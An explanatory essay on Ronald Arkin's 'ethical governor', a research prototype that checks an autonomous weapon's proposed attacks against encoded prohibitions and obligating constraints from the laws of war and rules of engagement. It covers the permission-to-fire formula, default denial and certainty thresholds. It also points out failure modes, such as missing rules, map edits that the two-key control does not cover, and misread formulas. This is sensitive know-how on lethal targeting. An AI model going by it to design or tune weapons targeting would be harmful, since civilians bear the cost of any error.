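# Prohibitions and obligations as a logical test for when an autonomous weapon may fire

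## Forbidden, obligatory and permitted actions in war

Once a person has activated it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) specifies that sensor processing, rather than human input, triggers the attack. The person who activates the weapon may therefore not know precisely what it will strike, or when, or where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A remotely operated drone is not an autonomous weapon if its operator makes every decision about targets and force. Some autonomous weapons do not use artificial intelligence.

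A weapon can count as autonomous even if people decide much of what it will do in advance. The United Nations group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) has been drafting elements of a possible international agreement. Its *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally covers any system that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if the operator has set the target's parameters. Under this wording, a drone sent to look for tanks in one valley for two hours is autonomous if it finds a tank and fires by itself.

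Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, borrows a blunter definition of autonomy in his chapter for a collection from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2017), as the ability to "pull the trigger" without a human starting or confirming the attack. Arkin writes that roboticists mean only that people have delegated a decision to a machine they programmed beforehand, though philosophers may take the word to imply free will. He lists cruise missiles, mines and close-in weapon systems (the automatic guns that defend ships against incoming missiles) as existing weapons close to this description, and cites a count of at least 30 countries that had such systems in use or in development.

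A soldier learns in training when he may fire. For a machine to make the same decision, someone has to write the rules in a form a computer can apply, and the first step is to distinguish the kinds of rule.

### The three categories

Moral philosophers and lawyers classify actions as forbidden, obligatory or permitted. An action is forbidden if doing it breaks a rule, obligatory if not doing it breaks a rule, and permitted if doing it breaks no rule.

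By these definitions, every action is either forbidden or permitted, and none is both. If the rules are consistent, every obligatory action is also permitted, because no one could comply with rules that both required and banned the same action. Many permitted actions are not obligatory, and these can be called "optional".

| Standing of the action | May one do it? | Must one do it? | Example in war |
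|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | No | No | Shooting a prisoner |
| Obligatory | Yes | Yes | Collecting and caring for the wounded |
| Optional | Yes | No | Attacking an enemy tank in open country, when no order requires it |

Forbidding an action is the same as making it obligatory to refrain from it, so one basic notion is enough to define the other two. Deontic logic, the logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden, writes these definitions in symbols.

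Attacks on enemy soldiers belong in the optional row. Killing a stranger because of the army he belongs to is murder in peacetime, but in war the law permits soldiers to attack enemy soldiers, within limits. It does not require them to. A commander who sees an enemy column on a road may lawfully attack it, or he may let it pass because he wants to find out where it is going, is short of ammunition, or has more important things to do. A weapon given only a list of forbidden actions could rule out the attacks it must not make, but it would have no information about which of the remaining attacks anyone wanted.

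### Where the rules come from

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, are the international law on conduct in armed conflict. They consist of treaties, including the Geneva Conventions of 1949, and custom that states accept as binding. One rule forbids attacks on civilian hospitals that care for the wounded, the sick, the infirm and maternity cases. It protects hospitals on both sides in every campaign, whatever weapon the attacker uses. The GGE on LAWS affirm in their draft that this body of law governs all weapons "regardless of the technology used".

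The same draft adds that the law imposes obligations on states, on the parties to a conflict and on individuals, "not on machines". A robot therefore cannot breach the laws of war, though the people who build, deploy and command it can. Engineers who encode a legal rule in a weapon's software give those people a means of meeting their own obligations, and humans remain answerable for bad outcomes.

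No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members met in Geneva in November 2026 and agreed to spend two more years working on an instrument, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The expert group is to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Until states agree on specific rules, autonomous weapons come under the general law that applies to every other weapon.

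Rules of engagement are a military authority's directives on when, where and against whom its forces may use force. Commanders write them for a particular operation and can change them for the next. A typical rule forbids a unit to engage the enemy outside the boundaries of its mission, so the unit must not attack an enemy tank two kilometres beyond those boundaries, even if the tank is a lawful target.

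Rules of engagement must comply with the laws of war because the authority that issues them is subject to those laws. A general cannot suspend a treaty by giving an order, and an order to shoot prisoners is unlawful whoever signs it. But he is free to demand more restraint than the law requires, for example to keep a war from spreading across a border, to stop allied units from firing on each other, or to avoid turning a town against his troops.

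The relation can be put compactly. Let L be the set of attacks that the laws of war permit, R the set that the rules of engagement also permit, and O the set that the rules of engagement require. If the authorities have done their work properly, then

O ⊆ R ⊆ L,

where ⊆ means "is contained in". An attack in L but outside R is lawful, yet a soldier who carries it out disobeys his orders. An attack in R but outside O is optional. An attack outside L should never turn up in O at all. "Should" matters here, because a hurried or careless staff officer can write a rule that demands something illegal, and the formula describes what he ought to have achieved.

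The laws of war mostly limit attacks and hardly ever require anyone to kill. The requirement to attack comes from a commander with a mission to accomplish. Arkin's design follows this pattern by taking only prohibitions from the laws of war, and taking further prohibitions and all of the requirements to attack from the rules of engagement.

### Discrimination, military necessity and proportionality

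Particular rules, such as the one about hospitals, sit alongside more general principles that bear on every attack.

Discrimination, which lawyers usually call distinction, means telling lawful targets from protected people and objects, and attacking only the targets. Soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight are also protected, even if they are in uniform.

Military necessity limits force to what serves a legitimate military purpose, which rules out destruction for its own sake. It does not excuse breaking the other rules, even if victory requires it.

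Proportionality is the rule that expected civilian harm must not be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. It does not require a response to match the enemy's attack in scale, as people often assume. If a small military convoy is parked beside an apartment building, the trucks are a lawful target, and the rule does not require that every civilian nearby escape unhurt. It forbids the strike if the likely deaths in the building are excessive compared with the advantage of destroying a few trucks. The same deaths might not be excessive if the convoy carried the missiles for an attack that evening.

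Some of these principles are harder to program than others. Whether a person is a combatant is a factual question, even if a camera image cannot settle it. Proportionality is harder because deciding whether civilian deaths are "excessive" means weighing them against the expected military advantage, and the two have no common unit. The parties must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians, which can mean waiting or choosing another weapon. Anews reports that the UN human rights office doubts whether machines can make the complex assessments that the law requires, a doubt that applies most clearly to proportionality.

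### The ethical governor

Arkin's attempt to build these rules into a robot began in 2006 with a proposal to the US Army Research Office, which gave him a three-year grant of $300,000. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, he recalled raising robot ethics at an Army strategy meeting and being surprised that nobody laughed him out of the room. The grant was far smaller than any of his earlier defence grants, and he suggested that this might reflect how enthusiastic the Defense Department was about the subject.

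Arkin (2009) set out two objectives in his final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*. One was to find out what soldiers, policymakers, robotics researchers and the public thought of robots that kill. The other was to embed in a robot's controller a code that would keep its behaviour within the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The Georgia Tech Mobile Robot Lab calls the intended result "an artificial conscience" on the project's web page, which has the same title.

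The opinion survey came first, and its results were not especially encouraging for the second objective. Of those who answered the online questionnaire, 56% found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life, in both open warfare and covert operations. Two thirds wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, and 69% thought that robots would make wars easier to start. The typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties with higher education and a positive attitude to robots, and only 11% were women, so these percentages do not represent the general population. Such a group would probably be more accepting of lethal autonomous robots than most people.

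Arkin and his students then designed the ethical governor, a software check between the robot's controller and its weapons. It is named after James Watt's governor, a mechanical device that kept a steam engine within safe limits. When the controller proposes a lethal action, the governor passes it, changes it, or suppresses it by substituting a non-lethal action or none. The governor uses two sets of rules. A prohibition blocks the proposed lethal action when the rule's condition is true of the situation. An obligating constraint is a rule whose condition, when true, means that the mission requires lethal force. Arkin writes in his chapter for UNODA that an attack must violate no prohibition and must be required by an obligation that derives from a human commander.

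The project rested on a premise that Arkin described to The New York Times in November 2008 as his research hypothesis: "Intelligent robots can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can." The publisher of his 2009 book on the work, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, quotes the line to introduce it. His standard was the conduct of real soldiers, who are frightened, tired and sometimes vengeful. A robot would meet it by breaking the laws of war less often than they do, even if it was not perfect.

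Arkin gives several reasons in the UNODA chapter. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target, even if it risks being destroyed. Its sensors may become better than human eyes and ears, and it could combine information from many sources faster than a person can. It feels no anger or fear. It need not suffer from what psychologists call scenario fulfilment, the habit of fitting new information to a story one already believes. Arkin thinks this habit partly explains why the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He also thinks that a robot serving alongside soldiers could report their violations, and that its presence alone might deter some.

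The point about self-preservation is the most persuasive, since it depends least on future inventions. A soldier who waits to be certain may be killed, while a robot that waits puts only equipment at risk. But this helps only if commanders are willing to lose the equipment and the machine can detect its own uncertainty. The argument from emotion is weaker, because a machine without anger also lacks the pity that sometimes leads soldiers to spare people; 59% of Arkin's own respondents thought that sympathy would be a benefit in a military robot. Arkin presents all of these arguments as expectations about future machines, and none is a measurement of how often robots and soldiers break the law under the same conditions. In 2017 he still described the field as in the very early stages of basic research, with battlefield use likely a decade or two away.

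The governor was a research prototype. Arkin's group ran it in their laboratory's simulation software, where it controlled the weapons of a simulated unmanned aircraft. The Army's cover page on the final report states that the report's views are not an official position of the Department of the Army. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that he did not know whether the Defense Department intended to use the system, and that after handing in a project one gets "little or no feedback".

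The prototype is still worth studying because its designers had to make precise what military manuals can leave to judgement. Suppose the aircraft's controller proposes to fire on an enemy convoy. One list of rules contains many prohibitions, including some about hospitals and mission boundaries. Another contains obligating constraints, perhaps including one that calls for attacks on enemy convoys. The weapon can only fire or hold its fire, so the designers had to specify how the two lists together determine which it does.

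## Writing rules and situations as logical statements

A computer cannot apply the rule "do not attack cultural property" until someone defines cultural property, defines what counts as attacking it, and specifies how the machine will recognize both. In the system Arkin's group designed, people write each rule before a mission as a condition that is either true or false. During the mission, software describes the situation in short statements that use the same vocabulary, and the governor compares those statements with the rules.

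Arkin's group made the rules easier to write as logical statements by leaving out most of the law. In *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, the robot-law researcher Weng (2017) asked Arkin how he had put legal rules into machine-readable form, and Arkin answered that his group never tried to capture all of them. He wants such weapons to work only in narrow situations, such as clearing a building or countering snipers, and the designers encode only the rules relevant there. A robot clearing a room must not shoot civilians or anyone who has surrendered. An armed aircraft must not fire outside its kill zone (the area where its rules of engagement let it attack), or release a weapon that would damage a mosque, a church or other cultural property. Arkin would also use these weapons only in intense fighting between states, not in counter-insurgency, where their performance would be harder to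 predict.

This is sensible, but it depends heavily on whoever picks the rules. If a robot clearing a building finds a field hospital in the basement, and nobody thought to include a rule about hospitals, the robot will have no such rule to stop it from firing.

### The constraint record

The governor stores each rule as a record with several fields, which its designers call a constraint. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner give the format and one completed example, a prohibition that protects cultural property.

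| Field | What it holds | The published example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition or obligation | Prohibition |
| Origin | Where the rule comes from | Laws of war |
| Active | Whether the rule is switched on for this mission | Active |
| Short description | A label for human readers | Cultural Proximity Prohibition |
| Full description | The legal text or rule of engagement | "Cultural property is prohibited from being attacked, including buildings dedicated to religion, art, science…" |
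| Classification | A category for sorting the rules | (no entry) |
| Logical form | The condition that the software evaluates | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

Only the rule's type, active flag and logical form determine how it affects a proposed attack. The type puts the rule in either C_Forbidden, the set of prohibitions, or C_Obligate, the set of obligating constraints. The active flag lets military staff keep a large library of rules and switch on the ones a mission needs. A rule whose flag is off has no effect, even if its condition is true. The designers also meant the flag to record an operator's decision to override a rule.

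The design sorts rules into five categories: military necessity, proportionality, discrimination, double intention and "other". Double intention is the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle that attackers must deliberately try to reduce civilian casualties rather than simply tolerate unintended ones. A rule's category only affects the order in which the software processes it.

The origin and the two descriptions are for people to read, and the software does not compute with them. When the governor suppresses an attack, it can show the operator which rule was responsible and what law the rule came from. Arkin told Weng that this gives logical rules an advantage over neural networks, which may give good results but cannot explain a decision to a human afterwards. However, the advantage covers only the rules. If a neural network has classified a truck in the camera image as an enemy vehicle,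 the governor can report that the target counted as discriminated, but not what in the image led to that classification.

### What the translation keeps and what it drops

The example's logical form joins two statements with AND. TargetDiscriminated is true if the system has identified the target with enough certainty. TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark is true if the target is close to a protected site. The prohibition is triggered if and only if both are true.

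This formula describes a situation, and the type field determines what follows from it. The designers moved the word "prohibited" to that field, so it does not appear in the formula. If a programmer changed the type to "obligation" by mistake, the same formula would require attacks on enemies standing beside churches.

The designers also changed what the rule is about. The legal text protects a building from attack, whereas the formula concerns the position of a target. If an enemy tank is parked outside a museum and the aircraft has a weapon small enough to destroy the tank and leave the museum intact, the formula blocks the attack, but the sentence quoted in the record does not forbid it. A designer worried about stray bombs might well prefer the stricter formula.

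How much stricter this is depends on what distance counts as "within proximity". The formula doesn't specify one, so another part of the software has to set it. In one of the laboratory's simulated missions, an enemy convoy close to a hospital triggered no prohibition, so the hospital rule must have used either a short distance or a different kind of condition. To check the weapon, a lawyer would have to read the code that produces the statements as well as the rules.

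The phrase "cultural landmark" replaces much of the legal text's detail. The fuller version that the group used for its simulations lists buildings dedicated to religion, art, science and charitable purposes, together with historic monuments, but the formula contains none of these words. Someone has to interpret the law and mark the places that qualify on the map before the mission. The simulated mission area contained a cemetery, which the software treated as a cultural landmark, though a cemetery is not a building and need not be historic. That was probably the right decision, but it was made by whoever prepared the map, not derived by the logic.

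The first half of the formula is odder, because the legal sentence does not make a cathedral's protection depend on whether the attacker has identified his target. Read literally, the formula is false if an unidentified vehicle is parked at the cathedral door, so the prohibition would not be triggered. This is harmless in the governor, where a separate check stops any attack on an unidentified target before the software reaches the prohibitions. But TargetDiscriminated adds no protection to the rule, and if an engineer copied the rule into another weapon without the separate check, the prohibition would not cover attacks on unidentified targets.

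The formula omits the law's exceptions. For example, a church can lose its protection if soldiers turn it into a military position.

The formula is still a usable approximation of the legal text, with a clear link to its source. Anyone can compare it with the legal text in the same record and dispute whether it fits, which is not possible with a soldier's memory of a training course.

### From sensor readings to assertions

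The other half of the job happens in flight. In one simulated mission, an unmanned aircraft follows a fixed route through an area with two kill zones and comes across a muster, or gathering, of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in the cemetery. Its controller proposes to attack them. The governor then goes through these steps:

1. A component called the evidence generator receives the proposed action, the sensor data on the target and its surroundings, and the mission files, which include the boundaries of the kill zones. It also receives any intelligence that comes from outside the aircraft.
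2. The evidence generator turns this material into assertions, which are true-or-false statements about the aircraft or its target. At the funeral they include the assertions that the target is within a kill zone, that it is discriminated, that it is near a cultural landmark and that it is a muster.
3. It puts the assertions on the "evidence blackboard", a shared store from which the rule-checking software can read them.
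4. Another component, the constraint marshaller, fetches all the active rules from memory.
5. The constraint interpreter matches the assertions to the names in each rule's logical form and works out whether the condition is true. In the prototype this was a small logic program based on Lisp, a programming language with a long history in AI research.

For the cultural-property rule, the interpreter finds both assertions it needs on the blackboard, which triggers the prohibition. It checks every other active rule the same way, then combines the results into a verdict.

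The blackboard keeps perception separate from the rules, so an engineer can fit a better camera and a lawyer can have a rule reworded independently, provided that both sides keep using the same names for the same things. A mismatch is easy to overlook because the rule still looks fine in the file. For example, if a new rule mentions TargetNearSchool but the evidence generator can't produce that assertion, the rule won't protect any schools.

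Each time the controller proposes an action, the evidence generator recomputes all the assertions and the interpreter re-evaluates the active rules. A verdict therefore applies only at the moment the governor reaches it, which suits a place where people and vehicles move. For example, if the soldiers leave the cemetery in trucks and drive several kilometres along an empty road, still inside the kill zone, the assertion about the cultural landmark will be false the next time the controller proposes to attack them, and will no longer trigger the prohibition. If they then drive into a village, they may trigger other prohibitions. The checks have to be fast enough to repeat for every proposal, and simple conditions help because a computer can evaluate thousands of statements joined by AND in far less time than an aircraft takes to turn.

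### The two memories

The governor keeps its rules in two databases. Long-term memory holds the laws of war and the standing rules of engagement, which stay the same from one mission to the next. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission, which the staff derive from that mission's operational orders.

Long-term and short-term memory differ in content as well as in how long they last. Long-term memory contains only prohibitions, while short-term memory can also contain obligations. So a rule such as "enemy convoys must be engaged" belongs to one mission and should expire when it ends, whereas the rule about hospitals remains.

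The two memories also differ in who can change them. A commander can rewrite the mission rules, but the design requires "two-key" permission to change the encoded laws of war. Two-key systems, such as those used to launch some nuclear missiles, normally require two people to act together so that no one can act alone in anger or by mistake. But a rule's effect also depends on data that the second key may not protect. The meaning of TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark depends on a map and a distance. If these are stored in the mission files, one person with access to the map could remove a church from it without the second key. A careful implementation would also require two keys to change the data that the permanent rules rely on.

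### Turning a degree of certainty into true or false

Cameras and radar do not produce certainties. The design therefore requires the perception system to describe each possible target by a pair, (p, λ). Here p is the class to which the system has assigned the object, such as combatant or noncombatant, and λ (lambda) is a measure of how certain it is. For each class there is also a threshold, τ (tau), which people set before the operation starts. With τ_p as the threshold for class p, the conversion is:

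- if λ ≥ τ_p, the system asserts that the object belongs to class p;
- if λ < τ_p, it does not.

Suppose λ runs from 0 to 1 and the staff have set the threshold for combatants at 0.95. The aircraft sees a group of men in a field and classifies them as combatants with a certainty of 0.88. This is below the threshold, so TargetDiscriminated is false and the governor will not allow an attack. The designers suggest that the aircraft could then increase its certainty by using tactics, such as flying round to view the men from another side, or by drawing on intelligence from other sources. If λ rises to 0.96, TargetDiscriminated becomes true and the governor goes on to check the prohibitions.

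From then on, the blackboard no longer holds the number, so the rules treat a certainty of 0.96 the same as one of 0.999. Because the conditions can only be true or false, the choice of τ is one of the most important decisions in the system. If τ is too low, the aircraft will attack farmers, and if τ is too high, it will hardly ever attack anyone. The logic doesn't determine the right value. The commander who sets it has to decide, before he knows what the aircraft will find, how great a risk of killing the wrong people he will accept.

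Separate thresholds for separate classes are useful because some mistakes are worse than others. A weapon ought to need strong evidence before it treats a man as a combatant, but a modest chance that a building is a hospital should be enough to count it as one. The staff could set a high threshold for combatants and a low one for hospitals. A single threshold of 0.95 would be dangerous, because the software would disregard a 90% chance that a building was a hospital.

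All of this assumes that λ is a reliable measure of certainty, since a classifier that is confident but wrong will still pass the threshold. The design requires the perception system to supply λ but doesn't specify how to update it when new intelligence arrives, except that the method would probably be probabilistic. Arkin and colleagues acknowledged in 2012 that accurate discrimination with measures of uncertainty was beyond the state of the art in most situations, though they expected machines to eventually do it better than people.

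### One rule in three logics

The cultural-property rule can take different forms depending on the logic in which one writes it. The simplest is propositional logic, which treats each statement as a single unit and joins statements with words such as "and", "or", "not" and "if". Let D stand for "the target is discriminated", C for "the target is near a cultural landmark" and B for "the governor blocks the attack". With ∧ for "and" and → for "if … then", the rule is

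(D ∧ C) → B.

The published logical form is the part in brackets, and the type field supplies the rest. C has no internal structure in propositional logic, so the formula cannot specify which landmark is meant or how many there are.

First-order logic (also called predicate logic) can look inside, because it has variables for objects and can make claims about all of them or some of them. With ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is at least one", the rule becomes

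∀t [(Discriminated(t) ∧ ∃b (Cultural(b) ∧ Near(t, b))) → Blocked(t)].

For every target t, if t is discriminated and some cultural landmark b is near it, the governor blocks an attack on t. This one statement covers any number of targets and landmarks. With ten possible targets and twenty landmarks, a propositional system that recorded every pair would need 200 separate statements about nearness. The prototype's rule avoids this because the evidence generator looks for a landmark near the current target and passes on only whether it found one.

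Deontic logic adds operators for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. If F means "it is forbidden that" and a stands for "the aircraft attacks the target", the rule is

(D ∧ C) → F(a).

B describes something the machine does, while F(a) means that the attack ought not to happen. F(a) can be true even if the attack takes place, in which case someone has broken the rule. Deontic logic can therefore be used to represent violations and reason about what should follow them, or to show that one rule forbids an attack that another requires. A filter that only has to stop certain actions does not need these capabilities.

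The governor's designers were inconsistent about which of these logics they used. Their design diagram labels the part that applies the rules "Deontic Logic", but the 2009 prototype encoded its conditions in propositional logic. In 2012 Arkin and colleagues reprinted the diagram with its deontic label, yet wrote in the same paper that the governor needed only first-order predicate logic.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because propositional logic is part of first-order logic. As long as the lists of targets and buildings are finite, a programmer can write any first-order rule of this kind in propositional form, though it will be longer. The deontic label fits more loosely. The governor sorts its rules into the deontic categories of prohibition and obligation, but the conditions inside the records contain no deontic operators. The designers did not regard the choice of logic as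 fundamental, and expected that others could replace their interpreter with a more sophisticated one.

Arkin keeps the logic simple because he thinks people have already done the difficult reasoning. Arkin and colleagues argue that the laws of war and the rules of engagement state fairly clearly which actions they require or forbid. The robot only has to find out whether a rule applies, such as the rule to leave churches alone, because diplomats and lawyers settled the reasons for it long ago. They thought deontic logic would be more suitable for healthcare or for closer relations between people and robots, which call for deeper reasoning. Other researchers wanted the logic to do more, among them Selmer Bringsjord of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, who has used deontic logic in work on robots that must prove an action permissible before taking it.

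Arkin's argument is surely right for a rule about the boundaries of a kill zone, because the rule is explicit, the coordinates are in the mission files, and a more sophisticated logic would add nothing. It is much weaker for proportionality, which the prototype handled with a numerical procedure instead of a logical condition. Even with that procedure, a person had to specify how important the target was.

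The group's later work suggests that the choice of logic was never the main difficulty. Arkin told Weng that his laboratory had adapted the governor for robots that help people with Parkinson's disease and their carers get along, replacing the laws of war with rules drawn from occupational therapy guides. Some of the adapted governor's triggers are simple, such as one person shouting at the other or starting to leave the room. He said the hard part was recognising when someone's dignity was suffering. A rule about dignity can be written in any of the three logics, but the robot can't apply it until something produces the assertion that a person's dignity is suffering.

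## How the two sets give one verdict

The constraint interpreter first checks each active rule against the blackboard. The governor then combines the results into one verdict. It can permit an attack only if no active prohibition is triggered and at least one active obligating constraint is.

Passing the test is necessary for firing but not sufficient. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype that runs the test only while someone has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, military necessity exists, and the target is sufficiently discriminated. If an attack passes, a separate procedure looks for a weapon and a release position that would keep civilian harm acceptably low. If it finds none, the aircraft does not fire.

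The test also needs a proposal to work on, because the governor never starts an attack itself.

### The formula for permission to fire

Let s be the present situation, and let c(s) mean that the condition of rule c is true in s, so that c is triggered. With ∈ for "in", ¬ for "not" and ↔ for "if and only if", the test is

Pass(s) ↔ [∀c ∈ C_Forbidden: ¬c(s)] ∧ [∃c ∈ C_Obligate: c(s)],

where both sets contain only active rules. In words, an attack passes if and only if every prohibition's condition is false and some obligating constraint's condition is true.

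Arkin's technical report of 2007, *Governing Lethal Behavior*, contains an earlier version. Apart from small differences in notation, it is

[∀c_forbidden: c_forbidden(S_i)] ∧ [∃c_obligate: c_obligate(S_i)] ⇔ PTF(S_i),

where S_i is the situation and PTF stands for "permission to fire". This formula has no "not" in it. Anyone who reads c_forbidden(S_i) in the ordinary way, as "the prohibition's condition is true", will conclude that the weapon may fire only when every prohibition is triggered. If the cultural-property rule were the only active prohibition, an aircraft that followed this reading would spare a tank on an empty road and attack one parked beside a church.

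Arkin meant the reverse. He calls a prohibition "satisfied" when the proposed attack complies with it, which means the prohibition's condition is false. Arkin and colleagues wrote in 2009 that C_Forbidden is satisfied only if the interpreter evaluates all of its constraints to false. An obligating constraint, however, is satisfied when its condition is true. The same notation therefore means "complied with" on the left of the formula and "true" in the middle. This is more confusing because logicians call a formula satisfied when it is true.

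The extra "¬" matters most to whoever writes the code. Each prohibition's logical form describes the forbidden circumstances, so the software has to check that those circumstances are absent.

The 2009 report also contains an error in one sentence, which requires that C_Forbidden "or" C_Obligate be satisfied before the robot uses lethal force. The algorithm and the rest of the text require both. With "or", the governor would permit any attack that broke no rule, even if nobody had ordered it, and any attack that someone had ordered, even one on a hospital.

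### The four cases

The verdict depends only on whether any prohibition is triggered and whether any obligating constraint is, however many rules there are. The examples below assume mission rules that call for attacks only on enemy convoys, musters and tanks.

| Any prohibition triggered? | Any obligating constraint triggered? | Verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Suppress | A lone enemy truck on an open road |
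| No | Yes | Pass, subject to the proportionality procedure | An enemy convoy on an open road |
| Yes | No | Suppress | A lone enemy truck beside a church |
| Yes | Yes | Suppress | An enemy convoy beside a church |

The lone truck on the open road shows how the design differs from a simple list of bans. A soldier could choose whether to attack the truck, but the governor treats every attack that nobody has called for as if the rules forbade it. The machine therefore has fewer lawful choices than a soldier in the same place.

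One triggered prohibition is enough to stop the attack on the convoy beside the church. The interpreter does not count or weigh rules, so the attack would still be forbidden even if ten obligating constraints required it.

The verdict can also be written with sets. Let Called be the set of attacks that at least one obligating constraint calls for, and Blocked the set that at least one prohibition blocks. With "\" for "without", the attacks that pass are

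Permitted = Called \ Blocked.

In practice, Called and Blocked overlap because an obligating constraint such as "enemy convoys must be engaged", one of the prototype's rules, is much too short to exclude every unlawful attack. It covers convoys beside churches as well as convoys on open roads, so the prohibitions have to remove the attacks the staff did not intend.

### The funeral in the cemetery

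The simulated attack on a funeral illustrates the test. The aircraft carries four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs, and its mission allows it to attack musters, small convoys and tanks inside its two kill zones. The cemetery is in one zone, and a hospital and an apartment building are in the other.

Arkin's group set the controller to propose an attack on every enemy target it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop. They expected a real system's controller to have ethical limits of its own, but in the simulation only the governor could prevent an attack on an identified enemy.

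At the funeral, the blackboard holds the assertions that the target is a muster, discriminated, within a kill zone and near a cultural landmark. Arkin and colleagues list three prohibitions that bear on the demonstrations, out of a larger number in use. The situation at the cemetery gives these results:

| Prohibition | Origin | Relevant facts | Triggered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not engage enemy units outside the mission boundaries | Rules of engagement | The target is inside a kill zone | No |
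| Do not attack cultural property | Laws of war | The target is discriminated and near a cultural landmark | Yes |
| Do not attack civilian hospitals | Laws of war | The hospital is in the other kill zone | No |

One of the three prohibitions is triggered, so C_Forbidden is not satisfied and the attack fails the test. The mission rules may well include an obligating constraint for musters, like the one for convoys, but it would not change the verdict. The interpreter checks the prohibitions first, so it does not need to check the obligations here.

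The interpreter then sends a suppression message to the lethality permitter, the component between the controller and the aircraft's actuators. In the prototype, the aircraft then continues its mission. The governor also reports which constraint caused the suppression to the deliberative system, the part of the robot that makes plans. Here, that constraint is the Cultural Proximity Prohibition, which originates in the laws of war. The robot or a human commander can use this information to make another plan, such as waiting until the soldiers leave.

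If the mission rules called for attacks on musters, a single omission would reverse the result. Had somebody forgotten the cultural-property rule or left the cemetery off the map, the attack would trigger an obligating constraint but no prohibition, and it would pass. The proportionality procedure might not stop it. The mission gave its targets a military necessity of 2 on a scale of 1 to 5, and at that level the prototype accepted low collateral damage. If all the mourners were enemy soldiers and no house stood nearby, there might be very little collateral damage.

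The funeral also shows when the governor can give a useful reason for its verdict. It can report which prohibition stopped an attack, but if the attack was stopped because no obligating constraint was triggered, it can report only that none applied. After an attack that went ahead, an investigator can find out which obligating constraint required it. To explain why no prohibition stopped it, the log can show only that every prohibition in the file was false, so he has to work out for himself which one was missing.

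### "All" and "at least one"

The weapon may fire only if every prohibition is false and at least one obligating constraint is true. A weapon with no constraints programmed into it therefore may not fire, because it has no obligating constraint that could be true.

If both sets are empty, the weapon does not fire. The test requires every prohibition to be false and at least one obligating constraint to be true. The first condition is vacuously true, because an empty set contains no prohibition that could be a counterexample. The second is false because there is no obligating constraint to satisfy it.

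The weapon also may not fire if the staff have loaded a thousand prohibitions and no obligating constraints, because lethal force stays barred until an obligating constraint requires it. This principle is known as default denial. Network engineers often configure firewalls the same way, to drop all traffic except the kinds on a list.

Arkin described the principle in an interview with Fondazione Bassetti. He started from the rule that a robot may carry a weapon but may never use it by itself. He would then add the prohibitions from the laws of war, followed by a bare minimum of obligating constraints for situations that existing technology could clearly recognise. He wanted these constraints to require the robot to fire, not merely permit it, so that it would fire "because it must" and not by choice. Someone must have obliged the robot to fire under those particular conditions, which also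 makes it easier to find the person responsible.

The order in which he adds the rules does not affect the finished system, since Called \ Blocked is the same whichever set the programmers fill first. But adding the prohibitions first is safer during development, because an incomplete list of prohibitions can do no harm while there are no obligating constraints. If the programmers began with the obligating constraints, the unfinished system would for some time permit attacks that they intended to ban later.

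Arkin and colleagues make clear in their report that only one of the constraints in C_Obligate must be satisfied before the weapon fires. Some readers think that all of them must be. The report invites this reading by calling the test for C_Obligate "a constraint satisfaction problem", a phrase computer scientists normally use for problems in which a solution must meet every constraint. If every obligating constraint had to be satisfied, an aircraft with orders to attack convoys, musters and tanks could fire only at something that was all three at once.

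The mistake would also remove default denial, because "every obligating constraint is true" is vacuously true when there are none, just as the corresponding statement about prohibitions is. A weapon built on that reading could attack anything its prohibitions did not cover, even before anyone had given it a mission.

The scheme does not require the weapon to carry out every triggered obligation, either. When the convoy stops beside the church, the rule about convoys is triggered but the aircraft flies on, and the governor does not record this as a failure to obey orders. "Obligation" may not be the right word for such a rule.

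### What the rules leave out

Default denial depends on the closed-world assumption, which is that any statement a system cannot find or derive is false. People read a railway timetable this way when they conclude that there is no 3.15 train because none is listed. The governor treats obligating constraints the same way, so if the file contains no order to attack lone trucks, it proceeds as though no such order exists.

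The same assumption causes trouble for prohibitions. If the file contains no ban on attacking dams, the software treats dams as unprotected, even though the laws of war protect them. A missing prohibition therefore lets the weapon fire, whereas a missing obligating constraint makes it hold its fire. The software also treats any assertion missing from the blackboard as false, so missing evidence about a hospital can have the same effect as a missing rule.

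The term "default denial" is therefore slightly too strong. The governor denies any attack that no obligating constraint requires, but once a constraint requires an attack, the governor permits it by default unless a prohibition forbids it.

### Adding a rule

An advantage of Arkin's strategy is that people can build up the rules gradually, starting with a very limited set of circumstances and adding others as the technology proves reliable.

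Suppose a programmer adds a prohibition that blocks the attacks in some set N. Then, with ∪ for "combined with",

Called \ (Blocked ∪ N) ⊆ Called \ Blocked.

Every attack that passes after the change would also have passed before it. A new prohibition can only shrink the set of permitted attacks or leave it as it was. If the programmer instead adds an obligating constraint that calls for the attacks in N, then

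(Called ∪ N) \ Blocked ⊇ Called \ Blocked,

where ⊇ means "contains". Every attack that passed before still passes, and there may be new ones. A new obligating constraint can only enlarge the set or leave it as it was.

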